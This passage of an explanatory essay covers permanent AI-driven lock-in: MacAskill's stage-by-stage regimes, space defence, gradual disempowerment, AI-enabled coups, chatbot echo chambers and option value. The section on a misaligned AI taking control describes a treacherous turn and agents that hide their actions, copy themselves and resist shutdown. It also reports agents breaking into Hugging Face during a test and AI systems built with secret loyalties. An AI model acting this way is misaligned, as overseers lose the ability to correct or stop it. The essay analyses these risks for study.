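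MacAskill expects many of these technologies to arrive close together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, people would have had only 31 hours to think.

Rulers who extend their power by stages, like the government with emergency powers, may reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government secure 10 years in power, then 20 more, then 40, and so on. If h(t) is the ending rate at time t, the chance of surviving until then is

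S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if the integral stays finite as t grows without limit. MacAskill notes that this requires the ending rate to eventually fall faster than 1/t. His example might not meet that condition. If the leaders have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage and each stage is twice as long as the last, they will eventually fall, though they would have about a 42 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 25 per cent chance of lasting a billion. If the risk also halved at each stage, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

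MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how much possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his judgement, and his essay supports it with possible mechanisms rather than a calculation.

### Settling the stars

Space settlement could preserve an early distribution of power even without a world government. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If the first to arrive could keep what they found, whoever was powerful or rich at the start might hold most resources indefinitely.

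This depends on whether star systems are easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks they probably are, though he isn't confident. Attackers would have to move resources over many light years, and defenders could probably see them coming. The attackers' information about where to aim would be years out of date. Defenders could also surround the system with dust, which would devastate anything that hit it at close to the speed of light. Or they could threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

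Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours makes a similar case for whole galaxies in a 2026 video, based on an analysis by Beren Millidge. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way and could not change course, so it could hit a star but not a habitat that kept moving unpredictably. A missile could steer, but at 90 per cent of the speed of light it would give the defenders up to about 250,000 years' warning, and they would only have to nudge it off course. According to Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), the main problem for invasion ships is that they have to brake on arrival, so they must carry fuel for braking and use even more energy to accelerate that fuel at the start.

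These arguments are much weaker for neighbouring stars. Over four light years, defenders would have only about five months' warning of the same missile, and about two weeks' warning of one travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. They would also have to scatter into moving habitats, which use a star's energy less efficiently than fixed structures around it. Millidge cautions in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific things.

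Near the Earth, attackers may have the advantage. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that conflict in space favours the side that takes the initiative. Defenders could still have the advantage between distant stars, but a struggle near the Earth might decide who gets to settle those stars.

MacAskill points out that ideas can spread without any change in territory, so a defender's advantage would not by itself cause lock-in. That advantage could protect a free society as well as a tyranny. But people living under a tyranny in a well-defended star system could not expect outsiders to liberate them.

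### Competition and evolution

Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. The economist Robin Hanson had criticised him on it. By Karnofsky's summary, Hanson argued that a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, so competition would keep the world changing.

Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might end. Whoever develops advanced AI first, even by a few months, might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead in technology and take control of the Earth. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than attack. He claims only that these scenarios are plausible enough to make lock-in a serious possibility.

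Even if competition continued, people might not get to choose their future. In the world Hanson describes, the population grows until its members must work almost constantly to survive. Karnofsky replies that this outcome would itself be predictable, since the most productive and aggressive digital beings would fill most of the galaxy. If he is right, competition could permanently limit human potential even with nobody in charge. Such an order would also be hard to reform, because any group that chose a gentler way of life would be outcompeted by the others.

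Hanson developed his objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that one AI or organisation could improve quickly enough to take over the world. Even if one did, he expects it to face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

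The point about aliens shows only that the order might not last for ever. A billion years is still about as long as Parfit thought the Earth would stay habitable. The comparison with firms is also limited, since no firm can reload its founder or replace its whole staff with copies. The comparison with software is stronger, because a stored program doesn't wear out but programmers still have to keep altering it so that it works properly as the systems around it change. An institution in a changing world would also need to update its machines, and any update could change their values.

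Hanson's doubts about a takeover bear mainly on how likely a permanent order is. Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution, so their argument could be correct even if none ever arises. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill does more to explain how one could arise. He argues that progress during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Hanson had already doubted much the same kind of scenario, so the disagreement over how fast AI would improve remains.

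### The weakest step

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a learning system would keep its original goal for millions of years. Nobody has built a general intelligence whose goals are known to stay fixed as it learns. Hanson doubts that AGI systems would keep their values in a separate part of the mind that learning doesn't change, and Finnveden and colleagues don't assume that they would. By contrast, the argument about storage relies on familiar engineering, and the argument about disruption starts from an institution that is already dominant.

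Resetting a judge to its original state helps only if it can do without what it has learned since. If the world has changed a great deal, a fresh copy must learn about those changes before it can rule on anything, and that learning could change its values. Voting among copies has a similar limit. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority goes wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if a new argument has a 90 per cent chance of changing each copy's mind, voting raises the chance of a shift to 99.97 per cent.

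Finnveden and colleagues accept that intelligent systems that reflect deeply might converge on similar moral views from very different starting points, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. If so, an institution could preserve whatever values it liked only if it refused some kinds of philosophical inquiry.

The institution could stop its machines from learning anything risky. If it had rivals, they would keep improving their technology and might overtake it, so this works best for an institution that already dominates the world and can stop everyone else from learning too. If it halted technological progress before it could leave the Earth, it would also end with the planet, but the order could still last hundreds of millions of years.

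Drift might not free the people living under a machine government, though. The government could gradually abandon its founders' goals and still control the army, the economy and the surveillance system. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody solves alignment, misaligned AI systems are likely to rule the world, rather than ordinary human politics continuing. The doubt about learning systems is therefore a better objection to value lock-in, where the rulers' goals stay fixed, than to the permanent disempowerment of humans.

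## By what routes could people lose their choices for good?

An order that lasts forever could begin with a misaligned AI system taking control, or with a small group using AI to take control for itself. People could also lose influence gradually as governments and firms stop needing them, or they could settle on mistaken beliefs that their chatbots keep repeating to them. A society that feared these outcomes might restrict technology so thoroughly that the society itself stopped developing.

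*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way of getting it back. People might stay alive and even prosper. The paper argues that each step towards this outcome needs its own evidence, because showing that AI could cause serious harm doesn't show that the harm would spread or that nobody could repair it. Modest disagreements about each step can also produce a large disagreement about the whole route. If a route has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent.

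### A misaligned AI takes control

Developers train modern AI systems partly by rewarding good results, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways they never wanted. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this specification gaming. They also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share its developers' aims during training but reveals different ones once it is powerful enough.

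Such a system might seek control as a means to some other aim, without hating anyone, because more computers, more money and freedom from interference would help with almost any long-term aim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for this argument and stresses that it is conditional. Not every capable system must seek power or resist a shutdown.

In one possible takeover, companies and governments give AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) control of data centres, factories and weapons. The agents coordinate, hide what they are doing and copy themselves onto computers that nobody checks. People try to shut them down and fail. The agents don't kill everyone, perhaps because their training left them with some concern for people, or because feeding humanity takes only a tiny share of what they produce. Life might still be comfortable,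 but elections and protests would no longer change who ran the world.

Losing control of AI agents becomes hard to reverse once people can't shut the agents down or replace them without the agents' cooperation. There might be copies in too many places, or hospitals and power grids might fail without them. Until then, the loss of control would be a very serious hacking incident.

So far, people have seen only the early parts of this scenario. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later contained the agents.

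This was a bounded harm. It is good evidence that agents can do serious things nobody authorised, but the rest of the takeover scenario, including the claim that agents could keep control against people trying to stop them, is extrapolation.

A sceptic could reasonably find the incident somewhat reassuring, because people stopped the agents and developers can use what they learned to build better barriers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that control can remain adequate even if AI's capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, because safeguards may have started with a wide margin. If misalignment becomes apparent while systems are still weak, people will have many chances to correct it.

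Learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes come early and are small enough to survive. A system capable of a treacherous turn would behave well until it expected to succeed in taking control, so years of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Much of the disagreement about this route is about whether a dangerous system would reveal itself in time for people to stop it.

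### A small group seizes power with AI

Coups usually need a lot of people. If a plot depends on 20 commanders, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is about 1 per cent. If machines loyal to the plotters had replaced 18 of them, the chance would be 64 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the example shows how much the need for human cooperation may protect a country.

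*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this protection. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots passed their security tests and later took part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to take over.

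A government might begin replacing its staff with AI for ordinary reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies, and that those people can refuse orders. AI systems that worked as intended would not take bribes or build up power of their own, so they would appeal to any government that wants an efficient administration. By the time somebody planned a coup, the people who might have stopped it could already have lost their jobs to AI.

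A successful coup could still be a bounded harm. Grey and Segerie include AI-enabled authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people among the disasters that generally allow recovery. They treat a regime as an existential risk only if it is stable and nobody can remove it. A regime would probably become that secure once its rulers no longer depended on anyone who might refuse them and no foreign power could intervene. How long it then lasted would depend on the methods of preserving goals and preventing revolt that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

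Nobody has carried out a coup like this. Plenty of historical evidence shows that rulers depend on armies and officials, and there is no known case yet of a ruler managing without them.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use other people to control the systems. This risk might discourage a careful plotter, but if the commenter is right, some attempts at human dictatorship would end in an AI takeover.

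Rivals are a better reason for doubt. If several companies and governments had comparable AI systems, they could check one another's products for secret loyalties and resist a coup together. A dictator who controlled one country would also face the outside pressures that have brought down many earlier regimes. To make the loss permanent worldwide, the group would probably need a very large lead in AI, or an agreement with other rulers to leave one another alone.

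### People become unnecessary

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people lose their choices without anyone having to seize power. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. Part of the reason is that people deliberately control these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think a larger part is that these systems have never been able to work without people. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

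In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. People earn money because their work is useful, and firms make what people want to buy with it. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. The shift could begin before AI was capable of this, because employers and students would have less reason to invest in skills that might soon be worthless. People might get little warning from wages. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

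For states, the nearest parallel is the "rentier state", which gets much of its income from oil or a similar source. Its government has less need to tax its citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, so it can give less attention to everyone else. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position, and machines could also do the work of its police. But it would not necessarily stop answering to its citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

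Culture has depended on people too. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, an ideology could keep spreading however badly it affected people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern that machines spread easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality in other companies' models. The harm was slight, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent this.

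*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of cultural influence would be especially hard to resist because culture shapes what people want. People might feel only that their tastes had changed, and so see no reason to boycott anything or vote against it. This is difficult to test, because people's contentment would not count as evidence against it. There is some evidence that people do notice. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that society slowly became aware of the dangers of online radicalisation and social media addiction, though they fear that AI will create new dangers faster than people can learn about them.

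The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than now but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to buy food or energy because AI-run businesses could outbid them for the land and power. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of potential, since people could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own ends.

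Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the economic problem rather than solve it. People who once supported the state through their taxes would now depend on it, and it would have power over them. If the payments stopped, people with no other income would have nothing to fall back on, unlike someone who loses her savings but still earns wages. Giving the state more control over culture, to protect people from manipulation, would create a similar dependence.

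People would be unlikely to regain their influence once they could no longer pressure employers by striking, or governments by withholding taxes and refusing to serve. Votes might still matter, but only while officials and machines carried out the results. Kulveit and colleagues describe the final loss of influence as "effectively irreversible", but they explain how people might lose it in more detail than why nobody could ever restore it.

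*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a route in which governments spend their money and best staff on visible crises and hand more of their other decisions to AI. The experts who could have made those decisions leave, and nobody replaces them. Once expertise falls below a certain level, no institution is willing to pay to rebuild it. In Sahoo's simulation, governments reach that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. These estimates come from a model rather than from observations of real governments. The model also assumes that the threshold exists, so the simulation can't show that a real government would be unable to recover.

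Davidson, who contributed to the work on coups, criticises the whole argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people, and he considers gradual disempowerment much less likely than either of those dangers. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask them whether they were about to lose control, and change course if so. Shareholders and politicians usually want to keep their power, so it is hard to see why they would all lose it with good advisers available.

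He also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. That seems right if people can take the decisions back. A person who hires a good lawyer keeps control of her affairs as long as she can dismiss him.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that owners would keep control. Imagine two firms that ask their AI systems to make them as successful as possible, but only one insists on keeping people in charge. If this makes it fall behind by 1 per cent a year, it will be a little over a third of its rival's size after a century. At 5 per cent a year, it will be less than a hundredth. The firm could probably survive at the lower rate but might not at the higher one, even though nobody at either firm wanted to lose power. Human control might slow a firm very little if an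 aligned AI could run it for its owners and still let them overrule it. So the argument depends heavily on how much human control would slow firms down, and nobody knows that yet.

Davidson's other objection is about timing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas they may have no chance to respond to an AI takeover or a coup by the time the danger is obvious. History gives this some support. British kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war to keep his. Formal authority can still outlast real power, though, and ministers in Britain still act in the name of a king who has almost no real power.

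Jedlička thinks people would fight back, and cites past resistance to machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He notes that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. But the older protests had little lasting effect on the spread of machinery. Resistance would be most likely to succeed early on, while employers still needed the strikers and governments still needed human police.

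Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls the technology and public debate. If one large region kept people in charge, the others might still be able to regain control. But that region would have to stay competitive with, or at least secure against, regions that had handed more control to AI.

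### Chatbots repeat people's opinions to them

Beliefs might also become fixed without any change in who holds power. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from what people write and which answers they prefer. People who take advice from the models then write more text and judge more answers, which developers use to train the next models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could strengthen existing opinions until a whole population settled on a false belief and contrary evidence had little effect.

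Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines the answers and reports the result to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own opinions more than once. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group becomes confident of a false answer if

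(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just over 0.1. Below the threshold, new measurements gradually bring everyone to the truth. Above it, confidence from repeating old opinions grows exponentially while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly, so early mistakes outweigh any amount of later evidence.

Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, so the threshold may be harder to pass in a country of millions than its size suggests. In the basic model, the error is permanent only if people keep trusting the AI. The same equations imply that if they later trusted it so little that (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ fell below 1, their estimates would move back towards the truth.

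Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small language model different opinions on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model, the "authority", summarised all the opinions, and the 100 copies consulted it before revising their own. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four questions tested, the group ended up near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9. In one run of 200 rounds, about how people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average score started near 0.5 and finished at about 0.9.

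So the loop can make opinions converge, at least among language models instructed to consult an authority. Real people also have friends, newspapers and their own experiences. The copies received no new facts about the questions, so the simulations did not test whether evidence could change the group's opinions after they had converged. Qiu and colleagues list this among their topics for future study.

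They looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted more than 5 million concepts, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how widely users' messages ranged over the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

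The results were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Model updates gave clearer evidence for the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues looked for a sudden bend in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences would change more smoothly. They found a significant downward bend at all three switches for which they had data.

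Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the change didn't just come from different people using the site. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. On the main measure, the p-value was 0.07, meaning that a result at least as strong would occur about 7 per cent of the time if updates had no effect. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

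Even if updates did cause the drops, the drops fall far short of lock-in. People can write about the same concept and disagree about it, so a narrower range of concepts does not mean that users now agree. One year of data also can't show effects over generations. To become permanent, the loss of variety would have to continue, spread to people's beliefs outside their chatbot conversations, and survive both new evidence and declining trust in AI.

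Some things counteract this. People check facts, and models can learn from sources other than their users' opinions. Chatbots also differ from one another. Jedlička notes that some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects, while Elon Musk has advertised Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot. The world therefore has no single authority like the one in the simulations, although having a variety of chatbots isn't the same as having good information. Personalised chatbots might not help much. Qiu and colleagues expect them to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

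*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies harm to individuals in real chatbot use. It calls a person situationally disempowered if relying on AI leads her to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that are not authentically hers, or to actions that go against her values. Following an AI's advice doesn't count by itself. The study describes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as a more permanent and structural kind of disempowerment. Someone misled by a chatbot can still change her mind and act differently, but that would achieve much less if the economy and the state no longer responded to people.

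A temporary narrowing of opinion would matter more if people made an irreversible decision while it lasted. For example, they might choose the goals of a dominant AGI institution after most of them had spent several years taking moral advice from similar chatbots. Sahoo describes a related danger, in which the systems that run governments in 2050 still pursue the values people gave them in 2026, even if opinions have changed a great deal since then.

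### Restrictions that nobody lifts

A ban on advanced AI, adopted for fear of losing control to it, could also limit people's choices permanently. Suppose a serious AI accident frightens the public, and governments agree to a ban. To enforce it, they license powerful computers and inspect research laboratories. Inspectors then find that work in biology or robotics could help someone get around the ban, so governments restrict that too. Researchers retire and nobody trains new ones. A century later, the original danger might be manageable, but few people would know enough to recognize this, and the inspectors would have little incentive to investigate.

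People could lose their choices for good through what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A ban on AI would not be enough by itself to cause this, because people without AGI could still cure diseases and perhaps settle other planets, only more slowly. Most of humanity's potential would be lost only if those achievements needed advanced AI, or if the restrictions spread to most other research.

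Signs of the opposition that might start such a process already exist. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes against AI development and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life caused by people's expectation of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. He does not predict a permanent ban. That outcome is an extrapolation, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the protests.

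Jedlička also gives an example of a lasting technical decision. Britain settled a dispute over railway track width by law in 1846, and the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, later adopted the same standard. Once everyone had built tracks and trains to fit, changing the standard would have been very expensive. But a common width didn't stop people from improving railways, and it probably helped them. Japan's long rejection of guns is closer to a ban on a technology, and it ended after a foreign fleet arrived.

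That suggests restrictions are most likely to last if nobody is outside them. Suppose one world authority maintains a ban and has a 1 per cent chance of lifting it each year. The ban has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If three independent powers each maintain a ban with the same yearly chance of lifting it, the chance that all three bans last a century is about 5 per cent. Once one power lifted its ban, the others would have a strong reason to follow. Jedlička thinks the differences between American, European and Chinese rules on AI are likely to persist, which makes a uniform worldwide ban harder to imagine.

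A restriction can also be strict without being permanent. To protect human influence, Sahoo proposes that some important government decisions should always require human deliberation, even if this makes government permanently slower. He also wants constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that plan far ahead, though a supermajority could still change those budgets. Reversing a restriction would become unlikely only if its enforcers could also stop anyone, anywhere, from campaigning against it or voting to remove it.

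An effective ban on advanced AI would make that kind of control harder. The government would have to rely on human inspectors and police, who can change their minds, take bribes or refuse orders, and who eventually retire. It could avoid this by keeping advanced AI for itself. Then a small group would have sole access to the most powerful technology in the world, and the ban would protect that group's position.

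## What is it worth to keep choices open?

The usual argument for delaying advanced AI is that delay keeps a choice open, although a ban could trap people. People can normally adopt a technology later if they refuse it now, but they may be unable to withdraw it once they depend on it. An action's option value is the extra worth it has because it leaves a decision open until more is known. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to help governments decide whether to build on wild land.

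### Forests and factories

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates a model that Fisher and Kenneth Arrow published in 1974. A government decides whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent, but if the government preserves the land, it can decide again later. It doesn't yet know how much people will value the untouched land in future, but it will find out before the later decision. In the usual cost-benefit analysis, the government replaces the unknown future benefits with their average and picks the option with the higher total. This undervalues preservation because it leaves out the benefit of being able to use that later information when deciding whether to develop.

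Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying whether to destroy public forests for a proposed motorway around Paris. He proved that planners who rely on averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Later work found exceptions. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning may not favour caution if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one time to another.

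Firms face much the same problem as governments. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that a firm usually can't get its money back after investing, but it can often wait for news about prices and costs before it invests. In a 1994 book, he and Avinash Dixit compared the opportunity to build a factory to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that builds today gives up the right to decide next year.

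Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, much as Greaves says of permanence. But option value depends on whether today's decision takes away a choice that people would otherwise have later. This is usually a matter of degree. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests asking how far a decision's effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried.

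### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to deploy an AI system that nobody can withdraw later. The system has a 60 per cent chance of being beneficial, with a value of +100, and a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, with a value of −80. Deploying it now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average. Never deploying it is worth 0, so deployment is the better choice on a simple cost-benefit analysis.

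The government could instead wait and find out which kind of system it has, though this would reduce the expected value by 10. It would then deploy a beneficial system and refuse a harmful one. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50, which is much better than 28.

Waiting wins as long as it costs less than 32, because it removes a 40 per cent chance of losing 80. If B is the uncertain value of deployment, the general formula for what the information is worth is

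E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where E stands for expected value. The left-hand term is the average result if the government learns the truth and then chooses, which is 60. The right-hand term is the best it can do by choosing on the average alone, which is 28. The difference can never be negative, since a government that learns something can always ignore it.

If the government in power later deploys the system regardless of the evidence, waiting is worth 28 − 10 = 18, and deploying at once would have been better.

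Economists measure option value in two ways. Arrow and Fisher's measure, usually called quasi-option value, is how much learning adds to the value of waiting, which here is 50 − 18 = 32. Dixit and Pindyck's is how much the opportunity to wait adds to the value of the best choice available without it, which is 50 − 28 = 22. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that they are not. If waiting cost 35, the quasi-option value would still be 32, but waiting would be worth only 25, less than the 28 from deploying at once. The government should then not wait, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure would be zero. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify a delay.

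### Not knowing what to want

The government in the example doesn't know what the system will do. But people can know exactly what a choice would bring about and still be unsure whether it would be good. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they would face an existential risk, because the future they thought best might be dismally flawed. The 60 and 40 per cent in the example could describe people's confidence in a moral view, such as that a galaxy full of contented digital minds would be wonderful.

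Bostrom concludes that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He wants humanity to become much more intelligent and knowledgeable, better at global coordination, and richer in technology and resources, without corrupting its values.

Keeping humanity's choices open over the long run may require much more than leaving a forest alone, because it might mean restricting some choices now. Bostrom thinks we need more technology eventually, but he warns that acquiring some technologies before we have enough insight and coordination could doom civilisation. For example, someone might discover an extremely destructive weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against, and in a large enough population, somebody would use it. Nuclear weapons could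 have been like this if the material for them had not been rare and expensive to produce.

MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could work out what it ought to value before doing anything irreversible. Even a very long delay could be a small loss compared with the whole future. Bostrom considers a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. If a good future could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up only 0.001 per cent of it.

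But nobody knows when moral reflection would be finished, or whether it would produce the right answer. The worked example assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the government follows an answer that may be wrong, waiting still beats immediate deployment as long as the answer is right more than about 76 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent, waiting is worth 27, slightly less than deploying at once. The OECD makes the opportunity to learn a condition for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A long reflection that resolved none of the initial confusion would bring only the disadvantages of waiting.

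### What waiting can lose

Delay can also cause permanent losses. Some people will die before AI finds a cure that would have saved them. *Adding important nuances* points out that delaying an action often reduces its benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether.

The delay itself might become permanent, for example if inspectors never lift a ban. Suppose that, in the worked example, the government might lose the ability to deploy the system even if it turns out to be beneficial. Waiting is still better than deploying at once if the chance of this is less than about 37 per cent. At 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 20.

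Somebody else might deploy the system while the government waits. If the result would be the same whoever deployed it, the government should still wait unless the chance of somebody else deploying it is above about 69 per cent. The threshold would be lower if the rival were more careless than the government, because waiting would then risk a worse result.

Keeping choices open can therefore require action as well as patience. People would have to stop others from making the irreversible decision for them, and make sure they could still end the delay themselves.

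### Whether later people would choose well

Option value also depends on what people would do with the choice. In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, Oswald-Drummond criticises a popular argument for preventing human extinction. The argument is that even someone who doubts that the future will be good should want humanity to survive for now, because later generations will know more and can decide to end civilisation if that turns out to be best, whereas extinction is irreversible.

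Oswald-Drummond replies that the people in the worst futures are very unlikely to have the power or the will to stop. If they could reflect carefully and coordinate to do the right thing, their world would probably not have become so terrible. A dictator or a misaligned AI system that did not care what was best for anyone else might control the future.

In the worked example, suppose the later government always deploys a beneficial system but refuses a harmful one only a quarter of the time. It makes the right decision in 70 per cent of cases overall, but waiting is worth only 26, less than immediate deployment. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the government refused harmful systems more than about 31 per cent of the time. Its good decisions about beneficial systems add nothing to the value of waiting, because deploying at once would have brought the same benefits.

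Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, make a similar argument about settling space. They expect most of the harm in possible futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make today. Lukas Gloor adds that if thoughtful altruists end up in control, most bad futures will already have been averted. He still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because our descendants might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet.

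Anthony DiGiovanni warns that if people settle distant star systems before they have reflected enough, the distances between them could make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. A long reflection would probably have to come before large-scale settlement, and everyone able to launch a spacecraft would have to wait until it was finished.

Even if ordinary people stay in control, they might use their choices badly. One commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post fears that humans in control could punish outsiders severely, or accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous benefits. The commenter thinks the option value argument works best for someone keeping her own options open. She might become corrupt or selfish, but she can expect to share most of her later self's values. She has much less reason to expect that humanity as a whole will share them.

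Another commenter notes that option value comes with "option disvalue", since an open future could also include losing control and bringing about a worst case. Suppose waiting in the worked example carried a 5 per cent chance that someone would steal the system and cause harm worth −500. Waiting would then be worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 500 = 22.5, which is again less than 28.

Oswald-Drummond suggests only that some effort should go into making the future better if humanity survives, not that anyone should increase the risk of extinction. The objection seems right about survival, which by itself does little to guarantee that anyone will be able to choose well. It is a much weaker objection to preventing a permanent tyranny or an AI takeover, because doing so protects people's ability to choose, not just their survival.

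In the discussion below the post, Oswald-Drummond accepts an exception, because a bad lock-in could prevent something even worse. A charter that permanently forbade people to leave the Earth, for example, would also rule out a galaxy full of suffering. Whether such a charter was better than an open future would depend on how likely people were to use their freedom well.

### How quickly to adopt AI

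Economists have applied this reasoning to the spread of AI in their models. They disagree about how fast AI should spread mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harms.

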